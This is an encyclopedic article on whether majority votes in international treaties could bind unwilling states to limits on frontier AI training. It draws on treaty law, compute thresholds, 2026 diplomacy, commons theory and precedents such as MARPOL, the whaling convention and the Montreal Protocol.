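# Non-unanimous binding rules in international agreements on frontier AI training

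## The consent rule and the problem of the state that refuses

A non-unanimous binding rule in an international agreement obliges even states that voted against it or never accepted the agreement. Such rules are exceptions, because the world has no legislature and in most fields states make law for one another only by agreeing to it. A government that dislikes a proposed treaty can therefore usually stay out. Often this does little harm. An extradition treaty among forty states, for example, works well enough for those forty. A limit on training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems is more fragile, because one state with enough computing power could ignore it and build a system that the others had agreed not to build. This is why there is interest in whether most states could set such a limit and hold the rest to it.

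### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Treaty-making follows much the same stages in every field, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) is the standard statement of them. Delegates first negotiate a text and then adopt it, settling its wording. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many conferences prefer to adopt by consensus, which means that no state objects, and this in practice gives every participating state a veto.

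Signature comes next, but for most multilateral treaties it does not yet oblige a state to carry out the treaty. In the meantime, a signatory has only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. A state normally gives full consent by ratification, which formally notifies the other states that it accepts the treaty. Who must approve ratification depends on domestic law. An American president needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties. A state that missed the signing can usually accede later, with the same effect as ratification. Even then, the state may not be bound until the treaty enters into force, which for most multilateral treaties requires a set number of ratifications.

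A two-thirds vote at a conference therefore binds no state, whichever way it voted. It settles the text, which each government then accepts or refuses. Even a government that voted yes may find that its parliament opposes the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the usual cautionary example. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and the United States signed it that month, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Several of them never have, so it is still not in force thirty years after the vote.

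Under the consent rule, a treaty creates obligations for a state only if that state has accepted the treaty. Articles 34 to 38 of the Vienna Convention contain the rule and its qualifications. A state that has formally accepted a treaty is a *party* to it. Any other state is a *non-party*, even if it helped write the text and signed it. The United States, for example, is a non-party to the Vienna Convention because it signed in 1970 but never ratified, although its State Department treats much of the content as existing law.

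### Training runs and compute thresholds

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model at or near the highest level of capability then reached. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, over and over until the output fits the training data. Engineers count the size of a run in FLOP, floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that the chips perform. For the main phase of training a standard language model there is a simple approximation:

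total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments on which the model trains. The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out the correction. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens thus takes roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which special rules apply. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has passed 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers that cross either threshold must make assessments and disclosures, but neither law prohibits them from crossing it. A treaty could use a similar threshold to impose stricter rules, requiring its parties to monitor, license or ban any training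 run above it.

Computation is a practical yardstick because a developer knows roughly how much it plans to use before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until at least part of the training is over. Computation on this scale is also hard to hide. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 30,000 such chips for a little over three months. Inspectors can look for the chips, the buildings that house them and the power lines needed to supply that many.

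Compute thresholds measure danger only by proxy, and the proxy can stop working because of careless drafting or changes in technology. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this failure "governance misspecification" and includes compute thresholds among the terms it examines. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that first took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take only 10²⁵ a little over three years later, and a ban set at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Further training after the main phase, or more computation when the model is in use, can also raise capability in ways that a badly worded threshold misses. Any treaty built on a threshold would therefore need regular revision, and a party could oppose each revision.

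### What one refusal costs

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He listed threats including catastrophic misuse and loss of control over AI systems, neither of which would be confined to the state where the training took place. If a state refused a training limit, the states that accepted it would give up the commercial and military gains of a stronger model but still be exposed to its dangers. Some of them might then abandon the limit too, fearing they would fall behind. Companies could further weaken the limit by moving their training runs to data centres in non-party states.

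States refuse for different reasons. A *hold-out* withholds agreement to win better terms or block the rule, while a *free rider* is content for the rule to exist and benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. In a 1968 essay on shared resources, the ecologist Garrett Hardin proposed addressing such situations through coercion agreed to by a majority of those affected.

Very few states could undermine a training limit today by refusing to join it. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. By those figures, a treaty joined by every state except China would cover 85% of capacity, while one joined by every state except the United States would cover 25%. A refusal by a country with no large data centres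 would barely reduce coverage, at least until someone built them there.

Whether 85% is enough depends on what the limit is for. If the aim is to slow the field down or reduce the number of risky runs, a limit with that coverage would achieve a good deal. If the aim is to prevent anyone from building a system that humans cannot control, the result depends on the least restrained state with the means to build one. A single run uses only part of a large country's computing capacity, so the remaining 15% could well be enough. The case for binding unwilling states is strongest for those who fear an uncontrollable system, and much less urgent for those who think frontier systems pose ordinary risks that each country can manage for itself.

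### The outvoted party and the non-party

Talk of "binding the minority" conflates two situations that the law treats very differently. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and lets three quarters of its parties lower the threshold, and ten years later they lower it to 10²⁵. The first situation is that of a party that voted against the change, and the second is that of a state that never ratified the treaty.

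A party that voted against the new figure is an *outvoted party*, and the figure binds it if the treaty so provides. The state consented in advance by ratifying a text that contained the voting procedure, much as a shareholder accepts company rules that allow other shareholders to prevail. The disputed questions are which decisions this advance consent covers, how large the majority must be, and whether an outvoted party may escape the decision by objecting or by leaving the treaty. Drafters also face a trade-off, since a government that expects to lose important votes has a reason not to ratify.

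The old figure never bound a state that did not ratify the treaty, and under the treaty alone, no majority of the parties can bind that state to the new one. Anyone who wants the state to comply must either find a source of obligation outside the treaty or make refusal so disadvantageous that the state complies without a legal duty.

A country that loses a vote becomes a non-party if it lawfully withdraws from the agreement. A strong voting rule in an agreement that is easy to leave may therefore achieve less than a weak one in an agreement with strict terms of exit.

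### Where matters stand in late 2026

No treaty limits the training of AI models, though research and campaign groups have drafted several that would. Diplomatic attention to AI has grown quickly. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI in their speeches, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The UN had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July. It was the first international forum on AI to include all 193 member states, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* records, and a second session will follow in New York in May 2027.

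*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026, is the closest governments have come to a common demand for control. It had 22 signatories at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number at 21 countries and the Commission, and the text remained open to others. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. If the Paris Peace Forum's figures are right, the signatories together control at most a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.

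The Call is also milder than some of the coverage implied. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP news agency story in the Jakarta Post, described it as a demand for binding safety measures. The Call does use the word "mandatory" for testing models before release, in a paragraph about the safety protocols that companies should develop. The signatories ask less of UN member states, which they want to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states once models cross certain capability thresholds. The Call contains no FLOP figure, ban or voting rule, and as a joint statement it creates no treaty obligations, even for the leaders who signed it.

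Later texts have not gone further. On 9 November, nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration in Paris together with nine companies. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers promised to set up mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but their signatures do not commit the United States, which did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).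 Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to take up the proposal. At the same summit, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, a principle that would need some interpretation to be compatible with a worldwide cap.

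President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and said of the technology, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. A Chinese-language report on the meeting, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), gives his remark alongside the other members' positions. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls and insisted that international dialogue rest on consensus, which would give every state, including Russia, a veto.

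China's position is more open and less clear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council for solidarity and cooperation, with equal weight on development and safety. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. This does not mean China would accept a ceiling on training, let alone one that other states could lower over its objection.

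If both governments kept to what they said that September, they would pose different problems for the drafters of a training treaty. The United States would not be a party, so no voting rule in the treaty would bind it. China might conceivably join, and would then have good reason to bargain over how many votes it takes to outvote it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested to the Council that countries could avoid both problems by beginning with narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. But if every state must agree, the least willing one decides how narrow the agreement has to be.

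## The commons argument for coercion agreed by a majority

The usual argument for binding an unwilling minority comes from the study of shared resources. Its best-known statement is Hardin's *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which was mainly about population growth. Hardin most wanted to restrict the freedom to have children. Few readers now agree with him about that, but economists and political scientists have applied his reasoning about shared resources to fisheries, forests and the atmosphere.

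### Hardin's argument

Hardin imagined a pasture open to all herders, each of whom decides how many animals to keep. The owner of an extra animal keeps all the profit from it, but all the herders share the damage from its grazing. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow earns its owner 100 but destroys grass worth 150, a loss the herders share equally. The owner's share of the loss is only 15, so he adds the cow. The other nine have the same incentive, and once all ten have added a cow, each has gained 100 and lost 150. Even a herder who foresees this does better by adding a cow, whatever the others do.

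Hardin did not expect technology to solve problems of this kind. He began with two scientists' view that more weapons research could not make either side in the nuclear arms race secure. He also distrusted appeals to conscience, which put the whole burden of restraint on the people who listen and leave the pasture to those who don't. The remaining option was to change the rules. A community can divide the pasture into private plots. Where fencing is impossible, as with air, it can restrict use through taxes, permits and penalties. Hardin called the remedy "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His examples were ordinary ones, such as parking meters and income tax. Taxpayers grumble but support making everyone pay, including those who voted against the tax, because a voluntary system would reward the selfish.

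### When the herders are states

Hardin took for granted that an authority already governs everyone the majority wants to bind. A town that votes for parking meters has wardens and courts to enforce the decision, and drivers who lost the vote cannot opt out of the town's authority. States have no government above them, so any of them can stay out of an agreement, or join and then disobey. The international lawyer Laurence Helfer calls the first problem the participation deficit and the second the compliance deficit. Hardin's own opening example, the arms race, was between governments that no majority could bind.

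In *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2017) used US pollution control to show why the lack of a world government matters. Under a 1990 law, the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned power plants their initial limits on sulphur dioxide. Weitzman asked readers to suppose that the agency had instead let the plants negotiate their own limits, with no penalty for choosing lax limits or exceeding them. He wrote that everyone would have thought this crazy, but that the Paris climate agreement of 2015 works in essentially this way. He still thought the agreement much better than nothing.

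All states are exposed to the danger of a runaway AI system. Safety from it is what economists call a public good, because it protects every state, including those that did nothing to secure it. States are therefore tempted to leave restraint to others, as herders are on a common pasture, so the commons argument applies even though one country's training run does not use up another's computing capacity. But the harm may build up quite differently than it does on a pasture, which matters a great deal for what a majority can achieve.

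### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

Hardin did not work out how large the majority should be. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had offered a way to decide this six years earlier, in their book *The Calculus of Consent*. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* concerns a person who must choose a voting rule for a group of N members before the decisions themselves come up. This person expects two kinds of cost, and both depend on n, the number of members who must agree:

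total expected cost = C(n) + D(n)

C is the external cost, the loss the person expects from decisions that go against him. It is highest if any single member can act for the whole group, falls as n rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, when he can veto whatever would hurt him. D is the cost of reaching a decision, which rises with n. The best rule has the lowest total of C and D, and it need not be a simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock observe in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that someone who cared only about D would let one person decide everything.

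D rises steeply as the voting rule approaches unanimity, because members can hold out. If a proposal needs eight votes out of fifteen and one member demands too much for its vote, the others can turn to someone else. When all fifteen must agree, each member can try to extract the entire benefit of the agreement in return for its consent. The most stubborn member does best, and many worthwhile agreements never happen.

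Buchanan and Tullock expected a rational person to insist on something close to unanimity, or to prefer no collective decision at all, if a decision could impose very severe losses, such as the confiscation of property. *The Rule of Unanimity* describes an oil driller with more modern equipment than most of the others. Someone proposes an overall limit on drilling, with a simple majority setting each driller's quota. The well-equipped driller may favour a limit, since the others' drilling harms him, but only a veto would free him from all fear of the majority's decisions. A government whose companies lead in AI is in much the same position. It has the most to lose from an adverse vote and can refuse to join, so it is likely to demand a veto where a veto would most obstruct the limit.

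The theory also assumes that people choosing a rule cannot tell who will be in the majority later. They accept losing some votes because they expect to win others. But the United States and China would know in advance that a lower compute threshold would restrict them.

### Fifteen independent votes

The voting rule can greatly affect whether a limit is adopted. Suppose fifteen states consider a limit and each approves it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all fifteen approve is 0.9^15, or about 21%. Under a rule that requires fewer votes, the chance of adoption is the sum of the probabilities of every outcome with enough votes in favour.

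| Rule | Votes needed out of 15 | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 15 | 21% |
| Three quarters | 12 | 94% |
| Two thirds | 10 | 99.8% |
| Simple majority | 8 | 99.997% |

The chance of unanimity among all 193 UN members would be less than two in a billion. Even if each member approved with probability 0.99, the chance would be only 14%.

Governments' votes are correlated because governments follow allies, read the same scientific reports and react to the same disasters. If the fifteen states formed three blocs of five, and each bloc voted as one with a 0.9 probability of voting yes, unanimity would be far more likely than under independent voting, at 73%, and a simple majority slightly less likely, at 97%. This correlation partly explains why consensus has produced many treaties that would be very unlikely under the independent model.

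A veto may also lead a state to hold out for concessions on a limit it would have accepted under majority rule. If this lowered each state's probability of approval to 0.8, the chance of unanimity would fall to about 4%.

Governments also differ in how likely they are to agree. Suppose fourteen of them approve with probability 0.99 and the fifteenth with probability 0.1. A majority is practically certain, while unanimity has about a 9% chance. If the fifteenth state has most of the data centres, a rule adopted without its approval may achieve very little. The table gives only the chance that a rule is adopted, not the chance that it will work.

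### Ten states and two kinds of benefit

Whether a limit works without every state taking part depends on how each state's restraint contributes to safety. Suppose there are ten identical states, and each would lose 3 units by stopping its training of frontier models.

Suppose first that the benefit is cumulative, so that each state's restraint gives 1 unit of safety to each of the ten states, including itself. A state that stopped training alone would give up 3 units and gain 1, so it keeps training. If all ten stop, each gains 10 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. As in Hardin's pasture, these incentives produce free riders. If nine states stop and one continues, that state gains 9 and gives up nothing.

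Now suppose that each state receives a benefit of 10 units if all ten stop, and nothing if even one continues. The table shows each state's net gain.

| States that stop | Cumulative: stops | Cumulative: continues | All-or-nothing: stops | All-or-nothing: continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | – | 7 | – |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Suppose seven of ten states vote for a limit that does not bind the other three. If the benefit is cumulative, the seven gain 4 each. They may resent the three free riders, but they are better off than with no limit. If the benefit is all-or-nothing, the limit produces no benefit and the seven lose 3 each, so they would have been better off not holding the vote. In that case, the limit achieves something only if it also binds the other three.

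A treaty can spare the willing states this waste by not taking effect until certain named states have joined, as with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But this gives each named state a veto. A voting rule inside the treaty could bind the three if they had joined and were outvoted. If even one of them had not joined, the rule would not bind it, and in the all-or-nothing case the restraint of the other nine would be wasted.

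The reasons for refusing also differ. No state can free-ride on an all-or-nothing benefit, because its refusal destroys the benefit. A state that sees the danger as the others do would fall from 7 to 0 by defecting. States that still refuse must doubt the danger, distrust the others, expect a large gain from training, or be demanding something in return for agreeing. A holdout can demand a lot, because the tenth state's agreement is worth 7 to each of the other nine, or 63 in all. With a cumulative benefit, its restraint would be worth only 9 in all to them.

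The benefit of limiting frontier training is roughly cumulative for ordinary accidents and misuse, but closer to all-or-nothing for the single uncontrollable system that some people fear. Even in that case, a partial limit can delay disaster. If each state still training has a 10% chance per year of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of a disaster within a year is 65% with ten states training and 10% with only one. But if that one state continues for ten years, the chance over the whole period is also 65%. The delay is valuable if researchers use it to make training safer or diplomats use it to bring in the last state. If neither happens, the all-or-nothing case describes the long run well.

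Assuming ten equal states also makes a majority look stronger than it would be. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the United States and China together hold about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. A vote of eight to two could fail to restrain the two states that the limit was mainly meant for.

### A world assembly with one number to decide

Weitzman's "World Climate Assembly" is the fullest proposal for governing a global commons by majority rule. Its members would vote only on a minimum price on carbon emissions, which would apply in every country. Each government would collect the charge at home, for example as a tax, and keep the revenue. States would cast votes on behalf of their citizens, weighted by population.

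Majority voting suits the choice of a single number because states' preferences can be placed on one scale. Suppose countries with 30% of the world's population want a price of $10 a tonne, countries with 25% want $40, and countries with 45% want $80. A price of $40 beats $10 by 70% to 30%, and beats $80 by 55% to 45%. The middle voter's preferred price wins, which economists call the median voter result. This holds as long as each voter likes a price less the further it is from their favourite.

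Weitzman's main argument was that voting on a common price gives countries better incentives than negotiating over emission quantities. When countries negotiate over quantities, each wants a generous allowance for itself and strict ones for the others, and there is no obvious formula for setting the shares. A common price creates what he called a "countervailing force", because a country that votes for a higher price will pay more to cut its own emissions but also makes every other country cut. In the cumulative version of the ten-state example, a state deciding only for itself weighs a cost of 3 against a benefit of 1, whereas a state voting on a rule for all ten weighs 3 against 10. *Voting on Prices vs. Voting on Quantities in a World Climate Assembly* compared a vote on price with a vote on total world emissions, which would be shared out as tradable permits under a formula fixed in advance.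 Weitzman's model suggested that the voted price would probably distort economies less and be easier to enact.

Weitzman called such an assembly futuristic, perhaps even science fiction, and described it as "heroic" to assume that enough countries would give up their freedom to pollute. He thought they might do so only once climate change frightened ordinary people everywhere. He also explained how members would decide better than why they would join, though he discussed a possible link with William Nordhaus's "climate club", whose members would put tariffs on outsiders' goods to encourage them to join. He favored majority voting partly because of the poor record of UN climate negotiations, which run by consensus. Many take consensus to mean near-unanimity, and he thought significant progress was virtually impossible under such a rule.

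### Could states vote on a compute threshold?

A compute threshold seems well suited to Weitzman's assembly because it is a single number that applies equally to every country. It limits the size of each training run, so nobody has to divide a world total into national shares. A cap on total training computation would require that division and bring back the haggling Weitzman wanted to avoid.

The incentives are much less balanced for frontier training than for carbon. Nearly every country emits carbon, so nearly every voter would feel a higher carbon price. Only a few countries have companies able to carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the other countries voted to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, they would burden those few far more than themselves. Their own citizens and businesses would have to wait longer for better models, and some of these countries hope to build their own one day, but these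 losses give them only a weak reason to vote against a lower threshold. If votes were weighted by population, the United States would have about 4% of the total despite having most of the computing capacity.

The median result may also fail if some states think a half-measure is worse than either extreme. Suppose three states must choose between a strict threshold, a loose one and no limit. Ama fears AI most and ranks them in that order. Boro prefers the loose threshold, then no limit, then the strict threshold. Cano prefers no limit, but its second choice is a threshold strict enough to prevent disaster, because a loose one would burden states without making them safe. The strict threshold then beats the loose one by two votes to one, the loose one beats no limit, and no limit beats the strict one. No option is a stable winner, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.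 Cano's ranking is natural for a state that thinks a limit has no benefit unless it is strict enough to prevent disaster.

Thresholds go out of date as training methods improve, so states would also have to vote on them more often than on a carbon price. A majority could therefore vote on a single number to update a threshold that the main AI powers had already accepted, but such a vote is a poor way to impose the first threshold on them.

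### Commons without an outside ruler

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom doubted that people sharing a resource need outsiders to coerce them. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999), she objected that Hardin's herders are trapped only because in his story they cannot talk, make promises or change the rules, while many real users do all three. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she reported on 229 irrigation systems in Nepal. The systems run by farmers generally performed better than those run by government agencies. In several countries, governments took over forests that local users had managed but lacked the staff to guard them, so in practice anyone could use them.

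Ostrom also tested the point in the laboratory. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, examined whether people can keep agreements without an outside enforcer. Their title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that covenants without the sword were only words. Eight people at computer terminals received either 10 or 25 tokens each in every round. A token was worth 5 cents if a player kept it out of the shared pool. Tokens in the pool earned a return that the players split in proportion to what each had put in. If X is the total number of tokens in the pool, the return in cents was:

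F(X) = 23X − 0.25X²

The pool pays well at first, then less and less as players add tokens. The group earns the most when the pool holds 36 tokens. Self-interested players can be expected to put in 8 each, or 64 in all, because each ignores the loss that an extra token causes to the others. When each player has 10 tokens to invest, the overinvestment lowers earnings from 91 cents a round to 66.

The researchers then changed the rules and measured how much more each group earned from the pool than the same tokens would have earned outside it, as a share of the maximum possible gain.

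| Rules of the game | Tokens per player | Share of maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 10 | 37% |
| No talking, no fines | 25 | −3% |
| Repeated discussion | 10 | nearly 100% |
| Repeated discussion | 25 | 62% |
| Fines without discussion | 25 | 39%, before the cost of fines |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after costs |
| Group agrees its own limit and fines | 25 | 93% |

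Discussion helped even though nobody enforced players' promises. With 10 tokens each, players broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions. Fines on their own did little good. A player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents, but the cost of the punishment cancelled the gains. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, likewise found that punishment alone did not increase cooperation.

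Among the games with 25 tokens each, the best results came when experienced players could set their own limit and choose their own fines. Four of six groups did so, and their members broke the agreement in 4% of decisions. The two groups that reached no agreement obtained 56% of the maximum and had a defection rate of 42%. Groups that manage to agree on fines may be more cooperative to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

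These results are a weaker rebuttal to Hardin than they first appear. Talking was enough when players had few tokens, but with 25 tokens the temptation to cheat was greater, and the most successful groups used coercion they had agreed on themselves. Other experiments suggest that people will vote for penalties under the right conditions. In *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran), most groups chose a formal system of penalties when it was strong enough to deter and cost about a tenth of the possible gains. In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2005), most groups eventually voted to allow punishment of low contributors, and none ever allowed punishment of high ones. Taking part in the decision seems to matter too. *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement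 on internalized motivation to cooperate* (DeCaro, Janssen and Lee, 2015) compared 40 groups and found the strongest cooperation where members had voted on the rules and could also enforce them. An outvoted party has at least had a part in making the rule, unlike a non-party facing pressure from outside.

Ostrom's work is encouraging for a world without a government, since eight strangers built a small enforcement system in an afternoon. But she also wrote that many groups fail, and that Hardin's prediction holds fairly well when people do not know one another and cannot communicate. The major AI powers have some of the advantages of her successful groups, because they can communicate, they are few, and their largest data centres are hard to hide. However, her players had equal resources and could not leave the game, and fines came straight out of their earnings, whereas nobody can fine the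 United States or China that easily.

A more serious difference is that the harm from a forbidden training run could be irreversible. Ostrom's groups played for 20 to 30 rounds and could learn from their mistakes, and in the field she found that lasting systems punish a first offence lightly and repeated ones more severely. This works when a pasture can recover from one season of overgrazing. The groups that chose their own fines had a defection rate of 4%, which would be excellent for a fishery. But if eight states each had an independent 4% chance of breaking a training limit every year, the chance of ten years without a breach would be only about 4%. Where one breach could be fatal, a fine afterwards would come too late, so states would have to detect and stop a forbidden run before it finished.

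The small number of players also limits what majority rule can do. If only two states can carry out the dangerous runs, a majority of them is both, so majority rule would require unanimity. A majority can overrule one of them only if states with little or no frontier training also have votes, and the two would have to accept that arrangement before it could bind them as parties.

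## How existing treaties let a majority bind the minority

States have agreed to be bound by majority decisions in health, whaling, shipping, ozone protection and finance, though usually with a way out for those that are outvoted. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, called decisions that formally bind dissenters "relatively rare". Governments protect their freedom to refuse. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, recalls that they objected loudly when the UN Secretariat suggested that certain treaties might enter into force automatically, except for states that voted against them or opted out.

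The table lists seven majority rules, from the weakest to the strongest. Each applies only to states that have joined the treaty or organisation.

| Decision | Votes needed | How a dissenter escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the health regulations | Simple majority | Reject within ten months |
| Whaling catch limits | Three quarters | Object, usually within 90 days |
| Protected areas on the high seas | Three quarters, if consensus fails | Object within 120 days, for one of three reasons |
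| Changes to MARPOL's annexes (ship pollution) | Two thirds, then no blocking objection | Refuse before the change takes effect |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments (ozone) | Two thirds, with majorities of both developing and developed states | Leave the treaty |
| IMF amendments | Three fifths of members, holding 85% of votes | Leave the IMF |
| UN Charter amendments | Two thirds of members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | No exit clause |

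### Objecting in time

The International Health Regulations oblige 196 states to watch for dangerous outbreaks and report them to the World Health Organization (WHO). Any party or the WHO's director-general can propose an amendment. The World Health Assembly, where each member state has one vote, first seeks consensus but can adopt the amendment by simple majority. Governments then have ten months from the official notice to reject it or attach a reservation. Two months after that deadline, the amendment takes effect for every party that did neither, without the active acceptance that an ordinary treaty would require.

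The assembly adopted the latest amendments by consensus in June 2024. The amendments created a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each party to name a national authority for the regulations. The Biden administration had helped negotiate them, but the Trump administration rejected them on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, because it thought they infringed national sovereignty. They took effect for most other parties that September. The United States used the opt-out to reverse its previous government's position, not to escape a vote it had lost.

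Under the whaling convention of 1946, a commission sets catch limits in a schedule attached to the treaty. Members can change these limits by three quarters of the votes cast, and a change takes effect 90 days after notice. A member that objects within that time is exempt, even if it is one of the states whose whaling the limit most needs to restrict. After one member objects, the others get roughly another 90 days to decide whether to object too, so no country has to accept a limit before learning whether a rival has opted out.

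In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set the catch limits for commercial whaling at zero. Formally, this only changed the numbers. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union, a group that included the largest whaling nations, objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan later withdrew its own under American pressure. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the convention in 2019 and also resumed commercial whaling.

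The high seas treaty of 2023, in force since 17 January 2026, makes objecting harder. Parties can propose protected areas and similar measures, which a scientific body reviews. If the parties cannot reach consensus, three quarters of those voting can adopt the measure, but only after two thirds have agreed that every effort to reach consensus has been exhausted. The measure binds every party after 120 days except those that have objected. An objector must argue that the measure conflicts with the treaty or the law of the sea, that it discriminates unjustifiably against the objector, or that the objector cannot practicably comply. It must also take equivalent measures where it can and renew the objection every three years. The treaty is too new to show whether these conditions will limit objections in practice.

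### Silence as acceptance

MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, adds a way for a large group of dissenters to stop a change for everyone. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, administers it. The detailed rules are in annexes, which the IMO's environment committee can amend under article 16 of the convention. acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* reproduces the procedure:

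1. A party proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the committee considers it.
2. Two thirds of the parties present and voting adopt it.
3. The committee sets a deadline at least ten months away. The amendment counts as accepted on that date unless a third of the parties have objected, or parties whose merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.
4. Six months later it takes effect for every party, except those that have refused it or have declared that they must first give express approval.

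Annex VI, on air pollution, has 108 parties, according to the IMO. If all of them voted, adopting an amendment would take 72 votes, and the 36 on the losing side could still block it by objecting afterwards. But abstentions do not count, so if only 60 parties vote, 40 can adopt an amendment, and its opponents must then find 36 governments willing to object in writing. A few states could also block an amendment through tonnage, since Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register well over a third of the world's merchant fleet. If a training treaty copied this rule but counted computing capacity instead of tonnage, the United States alone could block any amendment.

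The IMO adopted tacit acceptance because express acceptance had failed. Changes to the 1960 convention on safety at sea required express acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and those adopted between 1966 and 1973 never got enough acceptances to take effect. Tacit acceptance has been the norm for 50 years, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by the shipowners' association BIMCO, and most of the changes are uncontentious. One such change, to the form in which ships log their garbage, took effect in August 2005 without objection, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database Project's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*. The IMO used the same procedure to make ships report how much fuel they burn.

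Tacit acceptance does not cover changes to the convention's articles or new annexes. These need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of world tonnage, and they bind only the parties that accept them. The committee can also choose this slower route for a change to an existing annex.

A single government can legally opt out of a MARPOL amendment about as easily as it can opt out of a change to the International Health Regulations. But opting out of a MARPOL amendment has less practical effect, because other parties can inspect foreign ships in their ports and hold them to the common rules. A shipping company gains little from registering its ships in a lenient country if the ports it uses enforce those rules.

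### Decisions with no escape except leaving

The best-known majority-voting rule without an opt-out is in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust the timetable for cutting production and consumption of chemicals the treaty already covers. A party's proposal must reach the others at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the parties voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice. A party that cannot accept it can only withdraw from the treaty, which takes a year.

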